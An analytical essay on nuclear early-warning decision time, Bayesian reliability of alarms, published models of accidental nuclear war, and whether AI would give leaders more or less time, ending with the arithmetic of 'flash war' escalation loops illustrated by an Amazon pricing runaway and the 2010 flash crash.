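The negative figure means that officers could not complete the normal procedure before the first warhead arrived, but they could shorten it. For *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed a former head of Strategic Command and a former Pentagon nuclear planner. She concluded that in a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president at once instead of working up through the ranks, and the Pentagon could transmit an order within a minute. Those two changes would give the president about two minutes instead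 of a five-minute shortfall, but mostly by reducing the time for assembling advisers. Even now, according to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time during exercises and real events.

Other estimates for the land-based case are a little higher. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have less than ten minutes, and Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote a figure of "at most twelve minutes". The lack of time has also affected the options presented to the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the book of war plans was too dense for quick decisions, so planners reduced it to a short list that a later military aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

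Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, point out that a president can always wait and gather more information. The deadline is for launching the silo missiles before an attack destroys them. American submarines at sea could retaliate later. In Blair's timetable, their first missiles leave 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. It is harder to ensure that someone would still be alive and connected to give the order, so Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. The seven minutes therefore come partly from physics and partly from a policy of keeping prompt launch available, which a government could change.

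### How much should a leader believe an alarm?

An alarm should worry a president more or less depending on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the relationship:

P(attack | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the prior, the probability of an attack in a given hour before any alarm. The system detects a real attack with probability d, and it raises a false alarm in an hour without an attack with probability f. Suppose d is 99 per cent and f is 1 in 10,000, or roughly one false alarm a year.

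In calm times, the prior probability of an attack in any given hour might be one in a million. A million such hours would contain one attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be true about 1 per cent of the time. If a severe crisis raised the prior to one in a thousand, a million hours would contain 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and still produce about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be true about 91 per cent of the time.

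The equipment is equally good in both cases. Officers are right to find the second alarm more convincing if the prior is correct, but nobody can measure the prior. If leaders think the risk is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million, they will have 91 per cent confidence in a warning that deserves 1 per cent. Intelligence software that misread an exercise could cause this error even if every missile sensor worked perfectly.

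A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces and bring rarely used equipment into service. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91 per cent would fall to about 50. Officers who relied on the peacetime error rate would then be far too confident.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

Specialists call the American rule of checking satellites against radar "dual phenomenology". Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the first, makes its errors independently and detects nothing. It would miss a real attack only 1 per cent of the time, so its silence divides the odds of an attack by about 100. In calm times the probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and in the crisis it falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the second sensor also reports missiles, the peacetime probability rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

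However, the second reading takes time to arrive. According to Knight-Boyle, the radars could pick up intercontinental missiles about ten minutes after launch, and Blair allows ten to fifteen. Before then, as in Petrov's case, the lack of a radar detection means very little. The radar report would therefore come during the president's seven minutes, perhaps only two minutes before the end. In the crisis example, a president who decided at minute nine would be acting on a probability of 91 per cent, which by minute fifteen would have changed to either 9 per cent or near certainty. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under such pressure might order a launch without waiting for the radar report.

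Geography makes the check less useful to Russia. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10, because its radars are closer to the likely targets and American submarines can fire from places where their missiles would take 15 minutes or less to arrive. Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, told Shipler (2022) that "the radar warning comes too late to provide a useful check". Theodore Postol, another specialist Shipler consulted, thought that Moscow could be sure of retaliating only if it gave officers in the field advance authority to launch.

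Podvig was less worried about false alarms in peacetime. He believed that because the Soviet Union could not count on having enough warning, it had planned to raise the readiness of its forces during a crisis and had not relied on launch on warning from day to day. Russian leaders would therefore have a strong bias against acting on a warning that came without a crisis. During a crisis, that bias would give much less protection against a false alarm.

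American practice has also relaxed the two-sensor rule in a crisis. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler recounts Blair's earlier finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence. International tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor. In the example above, this would mean treating a 91 per cent probability that the warning was correct as though it were 99 per cent. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a nuclear crisis it would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, which could make a false alarm more convincing.

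Shared software can undo the protection of requiring two sensors to agree, even if the rule itself stays the same. Two independent sensors that each give a false alarm once in 10,000 hours would both do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But a single fault in a program that processes data from both sensors can corrupt both readings. If just one false alarm in a hundred came from such a fault, a confirmed peacetime warning would be true 49 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent. If half of them did, it would be true 2 per cent of the time. Officers who still believed the sensors were independent would continue to put the probability at 99 per cent.

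Two separate programs may both misread an unfamiliar event if engineers trained them on the same past launches, even if one analyses heat and the other radar echoes.

The AI warning tools that Agahi describes could make each reading more accurate. If such a tool cut false alarms tenfold but left officers with a single merged reading, a peacetime alarm would be true about 9 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent but still far below the 99 per cent that two independent sensors can provide.

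Another of Podvig's objections to improving warning systems was that people are more likely to believe a false alarm from a system they trust. The danger depends on both how often false alarms occur and how often leaders believe them. He thought a serious false alarm was probably less likely in the American system than in the Russian one, but that American officers might be less inclined to question it. He also doubted that extra sensors and data links would calm a crisis. If one country's system detected an attack that the other's shared data did not show, suspicious officers might conclude that someone had tampered with the data. This is a fair warning against assuming that more information always helps, but it does not seem to justify leaving a known fault in place.

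### Will officers find the error in time?

Suppose false alarms take an average time m to resolve, and officers are equally likely to find the explanation in any given minute, however long they have been looking. Resolution times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of false alarms still unresolved after time T is exp(−T/m).

With five serious false alarms a year and an average resolution time of two minutes, leaders who have ten minutes to decide will face about 0.03 alarms a year that outlast the time available, or one every thirty years. If they have only five minutes, they will face about 0.41 a year, or one every two and a half years. Halving the time available therefore multiplies the number of unresolved alarms by twelve. Cutting the average resolution time to one minute would restore the original figure, because only the ratio of the time available to the average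 resolution time matters. AI could affect either the time leaders have or the time it takes to resolve an alarm.

These inputs are illustrative. When an alarm is unresolved, a leader has to decide without knowing whether the attack is real, and may well choose to wait rather than launch.

The assumption about resolution times is also too optimistic. With an average of two minutes, only about one alarm in 100,000 would last at least 23 minutes, which is how long Petrov said it took him to become certain in 1983. Real false alarms probably include many easy ones and a few very hard ones. Suppose that nine in ten average one minute and the rest average eleven, which keeps the overall average at two. With ten minutes available, 0.20 alarms a year would remain unresolved, six times as many as before. With five minutes, the figure would be 0.35, and a tool that halved the resolution time for just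 the easy alarms would lower it only to 0.32. The danger depends mainly on how quickly officers can explain the hard cases, which is hard to judge from an average.

### Published models of accidental nuclear war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from a first alarm to a launch, using NORAD's data on false alarms. They found that in a crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning. Modellers often use "launch on warning" only for a launch based on one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" for a launch that waits for evidence from both kinds. They estimated that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

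A rough calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats. At the highest rate, a 30-day crisis would include 21 of them. If one in thirty conferences lasted longer than the time available for a decision, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the crisis would be about 50 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that running out of time makes an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on this point. They made retaliation automatic once an alarm lasted too long, which left out the president. They also counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although many concerned real missile tests. The number of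 conferences had grown partly because NORAD had more sensitive sensors. Marsh's own model still supported part of their case. In it, accidental war was not very probable if the United States waited for both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, but significantly more likely if it acted on one.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure. In their model, a launch in calm times requires a serious false alarm to reach the national leader and the leader to order the launch. In a crisis, a minor alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the leader. They took their alarm rates from the NORAD data for 1977 to 1983, and assumed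 that a US–Russian crisis occurs about once in fifty years and lasts 13 to 30 days. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from a range for each.

They used the same exponential waiting model as above, with an average resolution time of 1 to 6 minutes and decision times based on Wallace and colleagues. Those decision times are longer than Blair's seven minutes because they start when the sensor evidence arrives, before anyone has reached the president. The table uses their central values for a crisis, when one kind of sensor is enough, and applies exp(−T/m), where T is the decision time and m is an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes.

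| Country and apparent attack | Decision time (minutes) | False alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 | 1% |
| United States, submarine missiles | 3.25 | 40% |
| Russia, submarine missiles | 0 | 100% |

A false alarm that looks like a submarine attack is therefore far more likely to still be unresolved when the time to respond runs out. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries had credibly moved their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual risk fell from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If only one country did so, it fell to 0.5 per cent.

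In the main estimate, the mean risk is 2 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean drops to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. About half of the mean risk therefore comes from periods without a crisis, which seems hard to reconcile with officers' scepticism about most recorded peacetime alarms.

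The explanation is the model's weakest assumption, the probability that a leader launches after a convincing false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had explicitly considered it, Boris Yeltsin in 1995. They used that case to derive a range of probabilities for calm times that averages one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If the true probability in calm times were one in a hundred, the calm-time part of the risk would be more than thirty times smaller than they estimated. The model can't show whether the annual danger is nearer to one in fifty or one in several thousand.

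Barrett and colleagues acknowledged this and advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They also assumed that Russian warning systems behave like American ones, and that false-alarm rates had not changed much since 1983, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. They used the number of past alarms that had not reached the president to estimate the chance that a serious one would, so fewer alarms meant less evidence of safety and a higher estimated chance. Reducing false alarms therefore lowers the calculated risk by less than one would expect. The historical record is little help in checking the results, because 37 years without an accidental war rule out only an annual risk above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

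The finding about submarines is more reliable than the estimates of total risk, because the guess about leaders' willingness to launch affects the figures before and after the move in much the same way. The finding still depends on the assumption of exponential waiting times and on the share of false alarms that would look like submarine attacks, which Barrett and colleagues also allowed to be anything from none to all. If the alarms most likely to deceive a president also take longest to explain, a few extra minutes would help less than they do in the model.

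## Does AI give leaders more time or less?

AI software might give leaders a few more minutes to decide, even if submarines stay where they are. It might also leave them less time, by speeding up the fighting around a crisis or by making a government fear losing its missiles. The same program could do both, so the effect depends largely on whether states use the time they save to think or to act sooner.

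### Where software could save minutes

Leaders would gain time if officers could recognise or rule out an attack sooner. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, argued that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster than people can, giving leaders longer to decide and to calm the crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects rushed leaders to fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. A few more minutes might allow slower, more careful reasoning.

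On Blair's timetable, if software made the three-minute assessment instantly, the president could start deliberating at minute seven and would have ten minutes instead of seven. But radar data on the missiles would not be available until about minute ten, so the president would have only satellite evidence during the three extra minutes. In the submarine case, the five-minute shortfall would shrink to two.

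Minutes saved after the decision would help more because they would push back the deadline for making it. If software cut the time between the order and the last silo launch from ten minutes to eight, the president could wait until minute nineteen to decide and would be more likely to have the radar report by then. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accepted this argument but pointed out that a launch procedure with fewer steps may also have fewer safeguards.

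For example, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War. Each could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds, which probably made leaders more comfortable with the change. But Russian missiles would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a war.

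Software could also prepare better options. Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the US State Department, thinks critics wrongly compare AI with days of consultation with many experts. According to his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), a president facing a nuclear warning will have only a few minutes and a limited menu of plans. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, officers might be unable to work out a new plan in time. A well-designed program could do so and estimate the civilian casualties each version would cause.

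This is a good argument for judging AI against current practice, but it applies better to choosing a response than to deciding whether the attack is real. Extra choices also take time to consider, which was Carter's complaint about the full book of war plans. A president shown a carefully tailored strike might be more willing to order one.

AI might save leaders the most time before any alarm is raised. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggested that software able to follow an adversary's forces in near real time could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was coming. If both sides knew this, a surprise attack would also be less tempting. Better intelligence would keep leaders' prior probability of an attack low when an attack was unlikely, so by Bayes' rule they would be less likely to believe a false alarm.

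AI might make the deadline less important. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp hoped AI could improve warning and also make retaliatory forces more resilient. For example, communication networks could repair themselves after an attack, and long-endurance drones could relay orders if satellites failed. A president who was sure an order would still reach the submarines an hour later would have much less reason to launch within seven minutes.

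### A faster conventional war

One argument that AI gives leaders less time is that it speeds up ordinary fighting. Military planners often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and try to complete it faster than the enemy. Ford quotes a former Israeli military lawyer who said that about twenty intelligence officers once needed some 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets, and that AI could now do this in a week. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions to keep up.

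A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose at such a pace might adopt launch on warning before any fighting began, or give field commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case they lost contact with the capital. Trinkunas and Lin list both possibilities in their *Introduction* (2026) to a set of journal articles on emerging technology. These measures would leave less time to correct a mistake in a later crisis, even if AI had no part in nuclear command.

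Ford worries more about this route than about AI in nuclear command. Leaders at war with another nuclear power have to win the conventional fight while avoiding nuclear escalation, and the two aims can conflict. Software planning the most effective conventional campaign might recommend destroying command posts that the enemy also uses to control its nuclear weapons. Leaders acting at high speed might not notice that their plan included such targets. SIPRI likewise warns that AI could push officials to react faster and so make errors, even when they use it only for conventional operations.

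Hypersonic gliders could also reduce the time leaders have to decide. A rocket carries them to high speed, and they then manoeuvre towards the target with guidance that depends partly on AI. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that they get much closer before defenders detect them because they can steer around sensors, which could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket launch. Radar confirmation would probably suffer more, and a president needs it most when the satellites may be wrong.

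Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for possible conventional defeat, often under severe time pressure, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Recent wars don't settle the matter. American and Israeli forces struck Iran at great speed in 2026 without nuclear escalation, but Iran has no nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin observe that new technology has not so far led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine, but Russia, which does have nuclear weapons, has not faced the sudden collapse that worries these writers.

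### When hidden forces become easier to find

Surveillance that reassures one government may frighten another. A satellite image showing that an adversary's missile launchers are still in their garages also shows where to aim. This puts pressure on the adversary to fire its missiles before they can be destroyed, which strategists call the "use or lose" problem.

Finding one launcher is much easier than destroying a whole force. Some analysts imagine satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones watching in between. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time. The attacker would need to track every launcher at once, despite decoys and other deception, and get a weapon to each one before it moved. American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Ford notes that Russia and China rely on mobile land-based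 missiles far more than the United States does.

Submarines are even harder to target. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explained that an attacker would have to detect an object underwater, identify it as a missile submarine, keep track of it, and bring a weapon within range. Small underwater drones have limited batteries and short-range sensors. They also communicate slowly and over short distances unless they use relays at the surface, which an enemy can jam. AI has improved greatly since that 2019 analysis, but better software will not by itself make batteries last longer or radio waves travel further through seawater. Horowitz still considered these obstacles serious in 2026.

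Larger forces are much harder to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, independently of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a ten-launcher force. Against a hundred launchers, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 per cent, and five would survive on average. This supports SIPRI's judgement that small arsenals are more exposed, although the assumption of independence would fail if an attack disabled a shared command post.

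Exposure changes how much evidence a leader would want before launching. Suppose a leader thinks that launching because of a false alarm would be five times as bad as losing the entire force to a real attack. If p is the probability that the warning is real, and s is the share of the force that waiting would lose in a real attack, launching looks better when:

p × s > 5 × (1 − p)

If waiting would mean losing a fifth of the force, the leader would launch only when more than 96 per cent sure the attack was real. If it would mean losing nine-tenths, 85 per cent would be enough. The crisis alarm in the earlier example had a 91 per cent chance of being real, so the leader with the more exposed forces would launch and the other would wait on the same warning. The factor of five is arbitrary, and many leaders might see no benefit in launching at all. But for those who weigh the choice this way,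 better enemy surveillance makes a false alarm more dangerous, even though it doesn't make false alarms more frequent.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned that a government might raise its alert level or delegate launch authority merely because it believed AI would soon expose its forces, even if the enemy's surveillance did not work. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, revisited Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to examine how AI might change the risk. He drew a connection to bargaining theories of war, which hold that technology helps cause wars more through its political effects than through changes on the battlefield. On this view, an exaggerated claim about tracking submarines could do harm during a crisis even if engineers knew it was false.

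### Competition for the saved time

Suppose two states in a crisis each need twenty minutes to prepare a conventional strike on the other's missile launchers, and new software cuts this to twelve. Each could spend the eight minutes saved checking whether the other was about to attack. But a state that did so might lose its launchers at minute twelve if its rival used the software to strike sooner.

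The table gives invented scores for one of the states, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes. The rival state has the same scores with the roles reversed.

| What the two states do | Score if launchers are exposed | Score if launchers are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the time to check | 3 | 3 |
| It strikes early while its rival checks | 4 | 2 |
| It checks while its rival strikes early | 0 | 2 |
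| Both strike early | 1 | 1 |

With exposed launchers, each state does better by striking early whatever its rival does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the rival checks and 1 instead of 0 if the rival strikes early. Both states therefore strike early and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by checking. The software saves eight minutes of work, but neither state gets more time to think. With secure launchers, each state does better by checking whatever its rival does, so both keep the eight minutes.

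Real crises may often lie between these extremes. Suppose a surprise strike gains less than peace, scoring 2, but the victim still scores 0. Each state now prefers to check if it expects the other to check, and to strike if it expects a strike. With these numbers, it should check only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to check. Schelling illustrated this fear with the burglar and the householder, and faster software makes it worse by leaving less time for reassurance.

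Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in a footnote that if only one side automates, faster action might strengthen deterrence and give its leaders more time, but if both sides react at machine speed, the result could be harmful. They linked this to Schelling's idea of a "premium on haste", the advantage that goes to whoever moves first. A government could try to reassure its rival by promising to use the time saved for checking, but it is hard to show a rival what software does, and a program that speeds up checking may look much like one that speeds up attack.

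Evidence from conventional targeting suggests that AI may leave people less time for each decision. Ford cites a report that an operator using the Maven software can sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. The operator could have used the software to examine the same 30 targets more carefully, but the reported benefit was a larger number of targets. Nuclear forces are under less pressure to approve targets quickly, because commanders do not need a new list of nuclear targets every day.

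Secure forces also make governments more cautious about AI. Horowitz expects states that are confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with it, and vulnerable states such as North Korea or Pakistan to find automation more tempting. If so, the states that most need extra minutes are the most likely to use them to react faster.

### Can software learn to recognise an attack?

Most hopes that AI will give leaders more time assume that it would make warnings at least as reliable as they are now. Cox and Williams argued in 2021 that AI could make nuclear early warning more accurate, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems. The main difficulty is that a program can learn what a launch looks like from missile tests and space launches, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train it on.

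The shortage of data is worse for software that tries to predict an attack before any launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates a coming pre-emptive nuclear strike. Intelligence services can count trucks and listen to radio traffic, but they cannot observe a decision that a leader has not yet made. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate.

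Messmer adds that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis. Engineers can run a warning system for years and measure how often it gives false alarms on ordinary days, but a thirteen-day crisis lasts only 312 hours. Even if the system gave no false alarms in that time, engineers could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in a hundred hours, whereas the earlier example assumed one in 10,000. Operators could therefore come to trust a program over many quiet years when it is still untested in the conditions that matter most.

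An adversary might also feed the sensors false data. Researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, misidentify it with high confidence. Trinkunas and Lin point out that armed forces everywhere have reason to corrupt the data their rivals collect. An attacker would usually want the warning system to miss its missiles, so officers who feared deception might stop trusting a sensor that detected nothing. A third country that hoped to set two rivals against each other might instead try to cause a false alarm.

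Engineers can argue that they do not need a real war to train a warning system. Physics determines how a rocket burns and how a warhead falls, so they can simulate thousands of attacks, along with unusual sunlight, broken sensors and debris from orbit. Software can also learn to recognize normal activity and flag anything else, without examples of attacks. SIPRI recommends that operators cross-check information from several sources and systems. Deceiving an infrared satellite and a radar at once would be much harder than deceiving either alone, provided that separate software processes each.

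These replies are more convincing for detecting missiles than for judging intentions. Simulations contain only what their designers think to include, and the designers of the radar system at Thule did not account for echoes from the moon. Trinkunas and Lin fear that data from war games and simulations could introduce errors of their own. Almost everything in a crisis is abnormal, and a program that flags unusual activity cannot determine whether the cause is an attack.

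The wording of an alert can help officers judge the evidence behind it. The Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggested that displaying "flash" would have described the evidence more accurately, though the officer would have needed time to interpret it. Some of the time that software could save is time people use to check its conclusions.

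Governments may also disagree about what makes a warning system better. American officials have worried most about false alarms. Chinese officials, according to research cited by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, have worried more about failing to detect a sudden disarming attack, and China has invested in AI partly to avoid missing one. Because of Schelling's tradeoff, software tuned to Chinese priorities would normally raise more false alarms than the same software tuned to American ones.

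### If no leader would hand over the decision

Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, thinks most fears about AI and nuclear war are misdirected. He argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Nuclear planners also have less need for speed, because most of their targets are large and chosen in advance.

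Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Ford expects few states to build nuclear weapons that fire themselves, although he treats the Soviet Perimeter system as a partial exception. Horowitz notes that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep their options open, so neither has much reason to give up control. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports using language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

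This view seems right about deliberate launches by a leader who is alive and in contact with the forces. It is less convincing when Singer extends it to advice, doubting that a leader would follow a machine's recommendation against his or her own judgement. A reader commented on the article that leaders would surely consult an adviser with vast knowledge and instant answers, if only as one voice among many. Even a leader who never asked a program for advice would depend on officers who had used one to sort the intelligence.

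The main dangers remain even if a human makes the decision. A president with sole authority to launch could still have less time to decide because of hypersonic weapons, fear of losing exposed missiles, or a conventional war that moved too fast to follow. Singer accepts much of this. He argues that AI is making humans more likely to decide to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and speed.

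The Soviet Union provided an early example of the problem with advice. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and identify when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to prevent decisive American superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched the leaders' existing fears. The program's assessments then reinforced those fears, perhaps more strongly because many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and found numbers persuasive. In November 1983, during a NATO command exercise called Able Archer, Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher readiness because it suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians cannot separate the program's influence from the other things that frightened Soviet leaders that year, but the leaders kept the launch decision for themselves throughout.

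## Could automated forces on two sides escalate before anyone can stop them?

VRYAN's assessments went to people, who decided how to respond. A different danger would arise if two opposing forces had software that could open fire without human approval. Each side's system would react to the other's, and the fighting might escalate faster than officers on either side could follow. Writers often call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" that hit American stock markets on 6 May 2010.

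The comparison goes back at least to an article in Defense One (2015), which discussed the crash alongside Petrov's false alarm and argued that a person in the loop could act as a "human circuit breaker". Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, developed the idea in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. They imagined a severe crisis in which both sides had deployed swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, close to each other. Each swarm's software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waited might be destroyed. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a simple malfunction could start the shooting. Neither side could rehearse the encounter, because the outcome would depend partly on the other side's secret software.

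Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, brought the term to a wider audience in Foreign Policy (2018). He pointed out that regulators can suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

Michael Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" (2019) covered arms races and deterrence as well as escalation in wartime, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that a country fighting at machine speed could win faster but also lose faster. Countries could fear sudden defeat even without a runaway exchange between automated forces, so evidence against such "flash wars" would not remove that fear.

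### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose side A fires one missile. Side B's software responds with b times as much force, and A's software responds to that with a times as much. One full round multiplies A's first move by a × b, so after n rounds:

size of A's latest move = (a × b)ⁿ

The exchange grows if the gain, a × b, is more than 1, and dies out if it is less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces the long-standing study of such loops in war to Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician who modelled arms races. It also identifies speed as the distinguishing feature of a flash crash.

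If each round takes 2 seconds and a person needs 60 seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and intervene, 30 rounds will pass first. The table also shows the result for a person who needs only 10 seconds.

| Gain per round | Latest move after 10 seconds | Latest move after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 times the first | 0.04 times the first |
| 1.1 | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| 1.27 | 3.3 times | about 1,300 times |

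Speed determines how far the exchange has grown by the time someone can stop it, but not whether it grows. With a gain of 1.27, A's response would only have doubled after a minute if each round took 20 seconds instead of 2.

Both programs can look reasonable to the people who wrote them. If A always responds with 5 per cent less force than it received and B with 34 per cent more, the force grows by a factor of about 1.27 each round. Engineers who examined A's software alone would consider it restrained. Two sides that try to respond in kind can also escalate. If each overestimates the force it has received by 10 per cent, the force grows by a factor of 1.21 each round, and after 30 rounds the latest move is about 300 times as large as the first.

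An exchange with a gain below 1 can still do a lot of damage. At a gain of 0.9, A's moves add up to ten times the size of its first before the exchange dies out.

### A textbook and a stock market

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen explained in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that two sellers were using software to set their prices. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the other program raised its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspected that the second seller didn't have a copy and was charging enough to cover buying one if a customer ordered it.

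The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so prices rose by 27 per cent a day even though one program always undercut the other. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day somebody evidently noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

Altmann and Sauer correctly cited this case as a runaway interaction between algorithms, but it's poor evidence about speed. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 days to reach the peak price, so the sellers had weeks to intervene. Apparently neither was checking the price.

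The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. At 2.32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its program to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then sold aggressively as the market fell. Their trading raised the volume, which made the firm's program sell faster.

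The contract's price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' standing offers had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. A very large sale started it when traders were already nervous. They recommended wider use of short pauses, which give other buyers time to return. But the five-second pause did not protect every market. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their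 2.40 levels.

The crash only partly supports Defense One's idea of a human circuit breaker. Petrov had many minutes to think, but no person could have assessed the market and halted it within a few seconds. The exchange relied on a rule that people had written beforehand and a machine applied.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Unlike a price, which can keep rising, an exchange of fire is limited by the number of weapons each side has. If A has 100 missiles, begins by firing one, and the gain is 1.27, it will have none left after about 13 rounds. This limits how far the exchange can spread, but with two-second rounds A would run out after about 26 seconds, well before the person in the example could intervene. A flash war between forces of this size would be short and violent, and people would have to decide what to do afterward.

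Weapons also take time to arrive. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, which is long enough for an officer to step in if the other side responds only after being hit. But software may respond to the launch itself. Two-second rounds are possible when both forces can detect each other's launches and have permission to fire when they do, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

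The gain also depends on the kind of response. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the attacker nothing new to respond to, so the gain is close to zero. Most automatic defences work this way, shooting at incoming missiles and shells from fixed positions, ships or trailers. Altmann and Sauer noted that some advanced systems can automatically target the source of the fire, which comes closer to the dangerous loop. Commanders can reduce the gain by restricting where a system may shoot, what it may shoot at, and how many shots it may fire.

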